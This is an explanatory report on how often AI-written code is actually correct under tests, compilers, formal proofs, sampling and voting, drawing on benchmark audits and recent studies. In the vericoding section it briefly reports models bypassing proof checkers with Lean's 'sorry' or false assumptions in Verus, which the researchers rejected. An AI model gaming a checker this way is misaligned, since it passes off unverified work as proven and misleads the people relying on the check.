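Suppose an agent writes 100 patches and 80 pass the tests. The audits of SWE-bench Verified give rough estimates of how many of those 80 would survive another check:

| Further check | Patches left out of 80 |
|---|---|
| All of the project's own tests (PatchDiff) | 74 |
| Strengthened tests (Yu and colleagues) | 64 |
| Maintainer's review, adjusted for the human baseline (METR) | 46 |
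| Maintainer's review, unadjusted (METR) | 32 |

These estimates come from different sets of patches, mostly by models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't predict a current model's results. But they show that the number of usable patches depends heavily on what "usable" means. If a patch only has to work, the number is probably between 64 and 74, plus any correct patches among the 20 that failed. METR's small check suggests there would be hardly any of those. OpenAI's audit suggests there would be more, because most of the tasks that o3 kept failing had faults, but OpenAI didn't count how many rejected patches were correct. If a maintainer has to accept the patch without changes, the number drops to between 32 and 46. All of these numbers could be lower on unfamiliar private code.

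The important figure for full automation is the error rate among the 80 patches that pass, which is roughly 8% to 20% according to these audits. In the earlier example, where an error costs $10,000 and a review costs $20, review pays for itself unless the error rate is below 0.33%. Even 8% is more than 20 times that threshold, so at those prices a company that relied on tests like these would still need someone to read the patches.

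## Experiments with compilers, tests and formal proofs

A project's own tests let many wrong patches through, but they are only one kind of checker. Others range from grammar rules, which guarantee that a text is a program, to formal proofs, which can guarantee the right result for every possible input. The faulty `running_totals`, which leaves out the last total, shows how much they differ:

| Checker | What it excludes | Does it catch the missing total? |
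|---|---|---|
| Grammar constraint | Text that isn't a program | No |
| Type constraint or compiler | Undefined names, values of the wrong kind | No |
| Runtime check | Crashes and illegal operations on the inputs tried | No, because the function never crashes |
| Unit tests | Wrong results on the listed inputs | Only if a test looks at the last total |
| Randomly generated tests | Violations of a general rule on the inputs tried | Yes, if the rule is "one total per element" |
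| Comparison with a trusted program | Any difference on the inputs tried | Yes, on the first non-empty list |
| Formal proof | Any violation of the specification on any input | Yes, if the specification requires one total per element |

### Constraints during generation

Software can reject some errors while the model is still writing, a method called constrained generation. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* describes a version that checks types, the rules about which kinds of value can go where:

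1. The model samples a token, and the software adds it to the unfinished program.
2. A partial parser and type checker work out whether any continuation could make the result a well-typed program.
3. If one could, the token stays. Otherwise the software discards it and samples another.

The model can therefore produce only well-typed programs. These include every correct program, but also many wrong ones, such as both versions of `running_totals`.

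Checking grammar alone prevents few compilation failures, because most come from type errors. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) added type constraints for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. Compilation errors fell by more than half across a range of models, and functional correctness rose consistently.

A constraint can also hide a mistake. If a model starts to write a call to a function that doesn't exist, the software makes it choose one that does. That may be the function it needed, or just another that accepts the same kinds of value. In the second case, the code is still wrong, but a compiler won't report the error as it would have reported the missing function.

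### What compilers and runtime checks catch

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, studied 86,726 faulty programs, of which 52,669 failed to compile and 34,057 hit an error while running. Seven models wrote the programs in C, C++, Java and Rust as answers to 1,651 programming-contest problems. One of the seven, GPT-4.1-mini, also sorted all the errors by cause. Its labels exactly matched those of human experts for 81% to 91% of a sample, depending on the language and the kind of error.

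The table shows some of the most common causes when the models received an ordinary prompt. The first three rows are shares of each language's compilation errors, and the last three are shares of its runtime errors:

| Cause | C | C++ | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 35.5% | 56.6% | 8.1% | 20.5% |
| Incompatible types | 21.9% | 20.3% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| Undeclared variable or function | 27.2% | 12.9% | 17.4% | 5.2% |
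| Index out of bounds | 51.1% | 60.0% | 45.5% | 28.1% |
| Out of memory | 32.0% | 10.7% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Numeric overflow | 4.9% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 44.0% |

The last row counts overflow errors, which happen when a result is too large for its number type. In debug mode, Rust stops the program when a number overflows, while C, C++ and Java usually continue with a wrong number. Rust programs had 2,508 overflow errors, compared with 427 in the other three languages combined. The problems were the same in every language, so many programs in the other languages probably had the same fault without anyone noticing.

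The results don't prove this, because models may choose different number types when they write Rust. The study also left out programs that ran to the end and printed a wrong answer. Some of those programs would contain silent overflows that ordinary tests would have caught. Other silent overflows would appear only on inputs larger than any in the tests.

The models then got up to two more attempts, with feedback from the failed run. When the problem was a missing import, that error disappeared about 80% of the time, but only 12.4% of the programs went on to pass all their tests. The pass rate was 5.3% for programs with undeclared variables and between about 3% and 10% for those with the common runtime errors. An error message usually identifies one fault, and most of these programs had others.

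These low repair rates are a poor guide to current systems, because most of the models were small and none was at the frontier even when the study came out. GPT-oss-120b, which the researchers added to make the study more current, had 102 compilation errors in C++, compared with 2,486 for the weakest model. Only one of the 102 was a missing import.

### Small changes to real projects

Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, ran model-written code through several checkers in sequence. They took 212 small commits from eight open-source C projects, including the video software FFmpeg. Of these, 187 fixed bugs, typically by changing four lines, and 25 added a short function. Three models each had one attempt per task, given the original file and the human developer's description of the change. The strongest was GPT-4o, which is now several generations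 old. Another, Qwen3-Coder, could not be run on 14 tasks because the files were too large for the researchers' computer.

The researchers ran each result through the Clang static analyser, which looks for dangerous patterns without running the code. It found 159 issues in GPT-4o's code and 61 in the human versions. But 71 of the 159 were undeclared names or syntax errors, which a compiler would also reject. Most of the remaining gap came from unsafe conversions between types, of which there were 64 in GPT-4o's code and 34 in the human code.

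The analyser found 61 issues in code that the projects had accepted, so rejecting all code with warnings would reject a lot of usable code. Minimising the number of warnings would also be a poor goal. Kadam found that when models repeatedly revised their code in response to an analyser, the number of warnings fell, but an AI judge rated the code lower for every model tested.

The next check was the projects' own tests, which were available for 157 of the commits. Of GPT-4o's patches, 124 passed, 19 failed and 14 didn't compile. Two doctoral students then inspected all the patches by hand, comparing them with the human changes and tracing inputs that should trigger each bug. In the seven projects with tests, they judged only 60 of GPT-4o's patches correct.

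At least 64 of the 124 passing patches (52%) must therefore have been wrong, and at least 77% of the wrong patches that compiled passed the tests. The most extreme case was FFmpeg, where all 56 patches that the researchers could test passed. The students judged only 10 of GPT-4o's 75 FFmpeg patches correct, so at least 46 of those 56 were wrong.

The main reason is that many of the original commits had no test for the bug they fixed. The existing tests could show that a patch broke nothing else, but not that it solved the problem. For 13 tasks in these projects, GPT-4o returned the code unchanged, so it still passed every test it had passed before. SWE-bench avoids this weakness by requiring at least one test that fails on the old code.

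### Generated tests and trusted programs

Software can generate millions of test inputs, far more than people can write by hand, but testers then need a way to check the results without a list of expected answers. They can check that every result satisfies a rule, such as "the output has as many elements as the input", or they can look only for crashes. Programmers call the second method fuzzing when the inputs are random or slightly damaged files.

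Random inputs find common faults but usually miss rare ones. For example, a function that reverses the digits of a 32-bit integer, so that 123 becomes 321, might start by removing the minus sign from negative numbers. This works for every value except the lowest, −2,147,483,648, because the largest positive value is 2,147,483,647. If the model's code doesn't handle this case separately, it fails on one input in 4.3 billion. A million uniformly random tests would have about a 0.02% chance of finding the fault. Good test generators deliberately include extreme values, which would catch this fault, but not every rare case is at an extreme.

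Fuzzing can miss many bugs. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to analyse 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, and the model found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

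If a trusted program for the same task already exists, differential testing can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results. It needs no rules or expected answers, and it checks the whole result instead of one property. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, used it to validate automatic translations from Rust into the proof language Lean. They kept a program only if the Rust version passed its reference tests and both versions gave the same output on every test. Of 2,356 problems, 2,045 (86.8%) got through the whole process. A program could drop out because it was mistranslated, because the Rust code was wrong, or because the code used a feature that the tools don't support.

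Most new software has no trusted program to compare it against. But a large part of programming is rewriting old code in another language or making it faster. In those cases the old version can serve as the standard, although any faults in it become part of the standard too.

### How a program and its proof fit together

These tests cover only the inputs they run, while a formal proof covers every input that the specification allows. The specification has to be written in a formal language, usually as conditions on a function's inputs and outputs.

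Here is a sorting function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The line that begins with `ensures` is the specification. It says that whenever one element comes before another in the result `b`, the earlier one is not larger:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The function throws away its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no elements in the wrong order, so the function meets the specification and the checker accepts it. Requiring the output to be as long as the input wouldn't be enough, because a list of zeros would then pass. The missing condition is that the output contains the same elements, each as often as before:

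```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

When the specification includes both conditions, only a function that sorts can pass. The proof checker works correctly in both cases, and only the specification differs.

A checker usually needs more than a specification to accept a correct program. For a loop, the programmer or the model has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true before and after every round. For `running_totals`, the invariant could be that `totals` holds the correct totals for the first `i` elements. The checker confirms that each round keeps the invariant true, then uses it to check whether the specification is met when the loop ends. In the faulty version, a loop over a non-empty list ends when `i` is one less than the length of the list, so the invariant guarantees every total except the last. The specification requires all of them, so the proof fails.

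Dafny and Verus (a similar tool for Rust) use an automatic solver for most of the logical steps. Lean normally needs a more explicit proof, which its small trusted core checks.

### The 2025 vericoding benchmark

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) call it "vericoding" when a model is given a formal specification and has to write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. They collected 12,504 specifications, many of them translated by language models from other languages or benchmarks, and tested nine models on those that passed quality checks. A model usually had five attempts per task and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

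| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The Lean row leaves out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications. The last column is the benchmark's headline result. Like pass@k, it is useful only if there is a way to identify the working answer, which the checker provides here.

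The differences between languages are weak evidence about which is best for reliable software. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, while a Verus proof has to rule out overflow. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that the models did worst in Lean because their Lean training was mostly in mathematics.

Models also produced answers that bypassed the checker. Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof, and Verus lets a programmer assume something false, which makes any claim provable. The researchers rejected answers that used such tricks and didn't let models change the specification. Without these rules, the false acceptance rate would have depended on how often a model used these workarounds.

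The specifications themselves remained a problem. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. One task in the collection is to write a heap, a data structure that returns its smallest element first, and prove that emptying it produces a sorted list. On its own, that requirement has the same gap as the sorting example, since a heap that loses its elements would satisfy it.

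If even one in 20 of the weak specifications accepted a wrong program, about 0.45% of accepted programs would be wrong, still above the 0.33% break-even point for human review in the earlier example. Later researchers have chosen their tasks more carefully. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran three of the benchmark's Lean collections and excluded six others because of their specifications. *AxDafny* (2026) compiled its verified Dafny programs to Python and ran the original contest tests on them, which can reveal specifications that are too weak.

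### Proofs in 2026

VeriContest, a benchmark from May 2026, has about a thousand contest problems in Rust with specifications that experts reviewed. The best model at the time, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 92.2% of the problems on the first attempt and a correct specification for 48.3%. Given both the specification and the code, it produced a valid Verus proof for 14.0%. Starting from a plain description, it produced all three for 5.3%.

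By October, agents could write the proofs that had previously been the obstacle. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated the code and specifications for all 1,007 problems into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems to prove. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

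Part of the improvement came from the set-up. GPT-5.5 had one attempt, while the agents had up to 40 official proof checks and unlimited runs of Lean in between. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task, with up to ten attempts, on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 by the tenth. So error messages from a proof checker were far more useful to this model than compiler messages to the older models in the study by Nogueira and colleagues. However, the model may have seen some of the benchmark's Verus proofs, which had been public since May. No Lean proofs of these theorems existed before.

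The experiment also shows how a strong checker can make up for a weak model. The researchers reran the whole benchmark but had a much cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, try each theorem first. Luna proved 1,146 of the 1,325 theorems, and Opus proved the other 179. The recorded cost fell from $1,792 to $643.

A valid proof in this system still depends on translations of the specification and the code, for which the evidence is less complete. Of the 1,007 translated specifications, 658 accepted every correct test case and rejected every deliberately altered one. An AI agent reviewed most of the others, though only a sample of 40 from one group of 178, and found no errors. For the code, the researchers found no difference between the Rust and Lean versions on 19,555 test cases, which came from only 105 of the problems.

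Other systems have made similar progress on existing benchmarks. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to prove all 318 theorems in a project where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. Ganguly and colleagues, working mostly at Amazon Web Services, used Anthropic's Fable 5 to prove or disprove the statements in all 189 tasks in VERINA, a set of small verified programs. In 2025, the nine vericoding models together had solved 25.4% of VERINA in Lean, but they also had to write the programs.

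Ganguly and colleagues then used their translated Rust programs to build a harder set of statements to prove. These cover details of real code, such as fixed-size numbers, nested loops and memory that changes as the program runs. Their system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000, with a limit of 30 minutes per statement. The process that generates the statements also produces some that are meant to be false, so the remaining 47.3% may include statements that cannot be proved. The researchers still consider the set far from solved.

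Larger programs are harder still. *Vero* (2026) asks agents to write both code and proofs for whole Lean projects with several modules, where a choice made in one module can make a proof in another easier or impossible. As of August 2026, agents fell short. The benchmark also lets an agent prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that the reference code is wrong, and these proofs exposed errors that the benchmark's creators then corrected. Such proofs can't expose a specification that is too easy to satisfy, like the one that accepts an empty list.

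### The largest verified programs

The biggest verification effort of 2026 started from existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in the 123 OSS-Fuzz libraries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. A proof checker checks the proofs, which are too long for any person to review.

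The specifications for the proofs came from existing fuzz tests, each of which feeds data into one part of a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. That is a much stronger guarantee than fuzzing can give, but it doesn't establish that the output is right, so a library that read every image as a black square could have the same proof.

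For one program, the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib, Claude also proved that the code follows the published standard for the format. Such a standard is valuable because people have already agreed on what the code should do, so nobody has to work it out from a vague request.

Another advantage of working on compiled code is that a compiler bug can't invalidate the proof. The proof relies instead on a model of the processor and operating system. The proofs for the OSS-Fuzz libraries assume a RISC-V processor, which has a fairly simple instruction set. The security company Zellic has extended the approach to the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a Linux process that runs a complete x86 program, including the standard C library built into it. Zellic and its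 partner V12 used frontier models guided by human experts, so the process is not yet fully automatic.

Proofs can also replace differential testing when a new version has to behave like an old one. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* reports that Harmonic's AI agent Aristotle fixed bugs in a C library for very large numbers and proved that a faster version gives the same results. Theorem's *lf-lean* applied the idea to an AI translation of 1,276 textbook statements from the proof language Rocq into Lean. People can write a single specification, that the translation means the same as the original, and use it for every statement. The project took about two person-days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand.

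### Where a near-perfect checker exists today

For some kinds of code, a proof checker can now bring the false acceptance rate close to zero at a reasonable price. They have in common a specification that is short, already agreed on or available from another program:

| Kind of software | What serves as the specification | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and data structures | A few exact conditions on the result | Whether the conditions are complete |
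| Compression, cryptography and arithmetic | A published standard or mathematical definition | Speed, and anything the standard doesn't cover |
| Translations and faster versions of existing code | The old program | Faults that the old program already had |
| Libraries that read untrusted files | "No crash and no memory error" | Whether the output is right |

Companies already use or are developing verified code of this kind. According to Lean (2026), the project behind the proof language, Amazon's software for adding random noise to protect private data has more than 12,000 lines of proof, and Microsoft is verifying its main cryptographic library as engineers rewrite it in Rust. These examples show that companies can use proofs in real products, but not that AI could have produced the code without human help.

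A $1.20 proof costs far less than the $20 review in the earlier example, so checking the code by hand is hard to justify where a trustworthy specification exists. Kleppmann expected the main difficulty to move from proofs to specifications, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that it has. They consider asking a model to formalise existing code a very good way to find bugs, but say that it doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct.

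Most business software has no specification of this kind. Nobody has written down exactly what a booking system should do when a customer changes a flight twice, and no formula defines what makes a web page clear. Programs that depend on outside services also need assumptions about how those services behave. For this software, the practical checkers are still types, tests and comparisons with earlier versions. The results on small commits show how weak a test suite can be when no test covers the change. A team can separate the parts that have exact rules, such as tax calculations or access permissions, and prove those correct. Serbanuta and colleagues, who also verify software for customers, say they don't yet know how much of their success will carry over to projects where someone has to write the specification from scratch.

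## Experiments with repeated sampling, voting and self-correction

With a proof checker, extra attempts help and have almost no downside, as Claude Opus 5.5's results on the Verus tasks showed. But most software has only ordinary tests, or no trusted check at all. Extra attempts can help there only if there is a way to identify the good ones.

### Many attempts with a checker

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured how much repeated sampling increases the share of problems a model solves. They ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model of that year, on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of reported issues from real projects. The model made 250 independent attempts at each task. It solved 15.9% of the issues with a single attempt, and 56% when counting every issue that at least one of the 250 attempts solved. The best system at the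 time solved 43% with one attempt.

This is a large gain, but smaller than the first figure would suggest. If every issue had a 15.9% chance per attempt, five attempts would have solved 58% of them. In fact, five attempts solved 29.6%, because many issues were much harder than the average. Brown and colleagues found that the share solved, c, often depends on the number of attempts, k, roughly as

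ln(c) ≈ a × kᵇ

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. A curve of this form through the results for one and 250 attempts reaches 90% only after nearly 900,000 attempts per issue. That is an extrapolation far beyond the data, but it shows how slowly the last issues yield. Some tasks may never yield. On programming-contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% with 10,000 attempts, while the Pythia models still solved nothing.

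Repeated sampling can also save money. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek cost $10.80 for the whole set, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved slightly fewer issues (26.7%).

All these shares are pass@k, measured with tests that came with the human fix, which a company with a new bug wouldn't have yet. For 11.3% of the issues, the same patch could pass the tests in one run and fail them in another, so some patches could pass by luck. Leaving these issues out made little difference to the results.

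In the same study, extra attempts helped little without a checker. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B found the right answer at least once for 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and for 98.4% in 10,000. The researchers then chose one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a model that scores answers. The best of these methods was right for only 40.5% of problems with 100 attempts and 41.4% with 10,000.

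### Retries with imperfect tests

A search that stops when a program passes the tests can end at a wrong program if the tests are weak. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first released as *Inference Scaling FLaws*). They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval task from each of several models. They used the original tests as the checker and the stricter EvalPlus tests to determine whether a program was correct.

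With unlimited retries, a model eventually passes the original tests on every task where it can pass them at all. Its accuracy then depends only on the share of its passing programs that are correct. This share was lower for weaker models, and for many of them it was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, so they could not have matched it with any number of retries.

In the data from Liu and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had almost the same residual error rate with one attempt per task. Retries probably widen the gap in this rate between strong and weak models because they let a weak model return programs for hard tasks it would otherwise have failed.

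Stroebl and colleagues also took false acceptances into account, counting a correct program as a gain of 1 and an accepted wrong program as a loss. If the loss is 4, accepting a program gives an expected gain only if the program has more than an 80% chance of being correct. That chance falls with further attempts, because mainly hard tasks are left. For all four models in this test, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, the best limit was five attempts or fewer, even though the calculation did not count computing time against further attempts. With a high enough loss, it was best not to try at all. With smaller losses, the best limit was much higher for some models, and the researchers found no clear reason for the difference.

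The checker sets the ceiling, so a better checker raises it. People wrote the tests in this experiment, which by design never rejected correct code. Tests that a model writes for itself may accept more wrong code and reject some correct code. In the later *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), however, Gemini 1.5 Pro sampled many answers and checked them itself. Its results kept improving as the researchers scaled this up, until it overtook OpenAI's o1-preview on reasoning problems. This result doesn't show how many wrong programs the same kind of check would accept.

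### Agreement in place of tests

Without trusted tests, software can still run the sampled programs and compare what they do. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, describe a method with four steps:

1. A model writes many programs for the same request.
2. A model also writes test inputs, without saying what the outputs should be.
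3. Software runs every program on every input and groups the programs whose outputs all match.
4. If the largest group contains at least a chosen share of the programs, the software returns one of them. Otherwise it returns nothing.

Suppose seven of ten versions of `running_totals` return `[3, 8, 10]` for `[3, 5, 2]` and three return `[3, 8]`. The largest group has a 70% share, even if its seven programs are all written differently. Token probabilities would have split that 70% among the seven texts. The method relies on correct programs producing the same outputs and wrong programs failing in different ways.

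The researchers drew 50 programs from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku for each of 212 LiveCodeBench tasks. About 65% of these programs were wrong. At one cut-off, functional clustering answered 36.8% of the tasks, with a reported error rate of 2% among those answers. At a stricter cut-off, it answered 15.6% and made no errors.

The 2% is probably a share of all tasks, including those that got no answer. The paper also lists a 1% setting, which produced 54 correct answers. If the 1% were a share of the answers given, a single mistake would exceed it, so that setting would have to be free of errors. But the paper's error-free setting produced only 33 correct answers. If the percentages refer to all tasks, about four of the 82 answers at the 2% setting were wrong, or 5%.

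That would still be a big improvement on 65%. In the error-free setting, the true error rate could be as high as 9% by the rule of three, because there were only 33 answers. The researchers also chose the cut-offs on the same tasks they used to report the results, so the error rate would probably be somewhat higher on new tasks.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, use disagreement to detect errors instead of choosing an answer. They define incoherence as the chance that two programs sampled for the same task give different outputs on a random input. Let E be the chance that one sampled program is wrong on a random input. Two programs can differ only if the first is wrong or the second is wrong, so

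incoherence ≤ 2E

If each input has only one right output, any disagreement between the programs' outputs proves that the model makes errors on the task, but it doesn't show which program is wrong.

The researchers sampled ten programs per task from each of 16 models and ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement between the programs' outputs exposed 69% of the tasks where a model made any errors on MBPP, and 66% on HumanEval. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), a longer version of the paper, also reports that the average error E on tasks with no disagreement was still 19% on MBPP, compared with 30% for all tasks, and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 11%. Agreement is good evidence that a program is correct, but these error rates are far too high for it to replace a reviewer at the prices in the earlier example.

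Generating more programs per task exposes more errors but costs more. For GPT-4o on MBPP, generating two programs per task exposed errors in 40% of the tasks that had them, ten programs in 72% and 50 programs in 81%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased the share from 54% to 81% at almost no extra cost, because the programs became more varied.

### A million steps without an error

Voting is much more effective when a task divides into small steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. In earlier experiments, models that wrote out the whole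 solution went wrong within a few hundred moves.

The new system, MAKER, used a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, for each vote on each move:

1. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy that solves the puzzle, the previous move and the current position.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. Software discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.
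4. The software collects replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

Each call sees only the present position, so the model has no long record of its own errors to continue.

Let p be the chance that a reply is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong replies give the same wrong answer. If p is above 0.5, voting favours the right answer, which wins with probability

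pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The chance of getting every step right is this probability raised to the power of the number of steps. For a million steps:

| Lead required (k) | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | 37% |
| 3 | 36% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | practically 100% |

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the system needs about four replies per step. To be as reliable without voting, the model could make only one error in 100 million steps. Longer tasks don't require many more votes, because the necessary k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

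The small steps are essential. If each call produced m moves, two replies would agree only if all m moves matched, and the calls would cost roughly 1/pᵐ⁻¹ times as much. With p = 0.99 and 1,000 moves per call, they would cost about 23,000 times as much.

Meyerson and colleagues first measured the error rates of several models on a sample of moves. They calculated that GPT-4.1-mini with k = 3 would have at least a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle. In the full run, it got every move right.

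### When the votes share a mistake

The voting formula assumes that errors in replies to the same prompt are independent. Meyerson and colleagues found that this was nearly true for most moves. When they ran the same 10,000 moves twice, no move went wrong both times. But in the full run, many more moves began with two wrong replies than the one or two that independence predicts. The excess was largest when software tried to repair malformed replies, and discarding them instead removed part of it. One move took 18 rounds of sampling to settle.

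A few moves like that can matter more than the average accuracy, because a single one is enough to ruin a million-step solution. Suppose the model gets one move right only 40% of the time, and its wrong replies are all the same. The right answer then wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and 16% with k = 4, so more voting makes the result worse.

Samples can share a mistake more easily in programming than in a puzzle, because requests are seldom as clear as a puzzle's rules. If a model misreads the instruction for `running_totals`, as in the earlier example, every version it writes may return `[3, 8]`, and more samples would only confirm that the wrong answer is common.

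Ravuri and Amarasinghe found this pattern in their remaining errors. On HumanEval, four wrong programs came from groups large enough to pass the cut-off, and in each case GPT-4o had misunderstood the task description. After the researchers added a clarifying sentence to each description, the model solved all four tasks with high agreement. On LiveCodeBench, the remaining errors were mostly overlooked constraints and unsuitable algorithms. If the 31 tasks with such errors had been left out, the share of tasks that the method could answer without a mistake would have risen from 15.6% to 43.1%.

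The results on incoherence fit this explanation. Even with 50 programs per task to compare, GPT-4o's errors went undetected on almost a fifth of the affected tasks. If wrong programs failed independently and in different ways, 50 of them would almost never agree. Sampling from several different models may help, because they are less likely to share a misreading. Ravuri and Amarasinghe report that programs from their mixture of two models tended to disagree in such cases.

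Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, note that majority voting reduces errors exponentially fast if each agent does better than chance and the agents' errors are independent given the right answer. Their own theory extends to tasks made of connected parts, such as the modules of a program, but it assumes that agents and checkers give either a correct result or none. It does not cover confident wrong answers or correlated failures.

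Most programming also can't be divided into steps with one known right answer. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, the researchers supplied the strategy, each position had one correct next move, and answers counted as the same vote only if they matched exactly. A model designing a program has to choose the parts itself. Several designs may be good, and exact matching would split the votes among them.

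Meyerson and colleagues consider automatic decomposition an open problem, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. In software, the closest match is probably a project that people have already divided into small functions with exact specifications. Functional clustering could then compare versions of each function by what they do, so versions could count as votes for the same answer even if their code differed.

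### Self-correction guided by uncertainty

Generating dozens of programs for every request is expensive, so it would be useful to retry only when the model is unsure. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, tested this with three models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. A probe estimated uncertainty from the model's hidden state near the end of each program. If the estimate was too high, the model wrote a new program, with a limit of five attempts. A second method retried until the program passed its tests, with the same limit. The table shows the change in pass@1, in percentage points:

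| Model | HumanEval, retry if unsure | HumanEval, retry until tests pass | BigCodeBench, retry if unsure | BigCodeBench, retry until tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −9.7 | +6.5 | −3.2 | +9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | −3.2 | +6.5 | −3.9 | +7.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | −3.2 | +25.8 | +5.8 | +20.0 |

Retrying on uncertainty broke more working programs than it repaired in five of the six cases, which lowered the score. The first draft always used the most probable tokens, while later drafts used random sampling. An unnecessary retry could therefore replace a correct program with an incorrect one, and the probe was too inaccurate to prevent this.

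The individual numbers are uncertain. The HumanEval test had only 31 problems, so a loss of 3.2 points is a single problem. The comparison also favours the second method, because it apparently retried until the program passed the same tests that were used for scoring, which can hardly lower the result. A developer's own tests might accept a wrong program, as Stroebl and colleagues found.

One of the study's uncertainty measures tracked correctness closely for two of the models, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.78. But it required sampling several programs and running the tests on each, so it can't replace testing. Rakasi and colleagues also tried a method modelled on AdaDec, which compares alternatives when the next token is uncertain. It lowered pass@1 in four of six cases, whereas He and colleagues had reported average gains on every benchmark. Rakasi and colleagues set their thresholds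 on different data and suspect that the thresholds didn't transfer.

Larger models may give better signals of whether a program is wrong, as the probes on Qwen3-Coder did for contest problems. But knowing that a program is probably wrong doesn't ensure that the next attempt will be better. Rakasi and colleagues suggest using uncertainty to decide when a resource-intensive test is worth running.

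## Code in use: repository records, company data and surveys

Tests, audits and proofs examine code before anyone depends on it. Once in use, a program receives inputs that no test covered, and its remaining faults lead to bug reports, repairs and outages. Records of these events could in principle reveal the rate of remaining errors, but they seldom show which code a model wrote or which later changes repaired a fault. As a result, researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions from them.

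### Five measures of defects

Software teams commonly track some version of these measures:

| Measure | Formula | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Defect density | Known defects ÷ thousands of lines of code | Longer code lowers it without removing any defects |
| Change failure rate | Changes that cause a failure in use ÷ all changes released | Splitting a large change into ten small ones can lower it |
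| Revert rate | Changes that someone later undoes ÷ all changes | Teams often repair a faulty change instead of undoing it |
| Rewrite rate | New lines that someone alters or deletes within a set period ÷ all new lines | People also rewrite working code, for example to add a feature |
| Escaped defect rate | Defects found after release ÷ all defects found | Undiscovered defects don't count |

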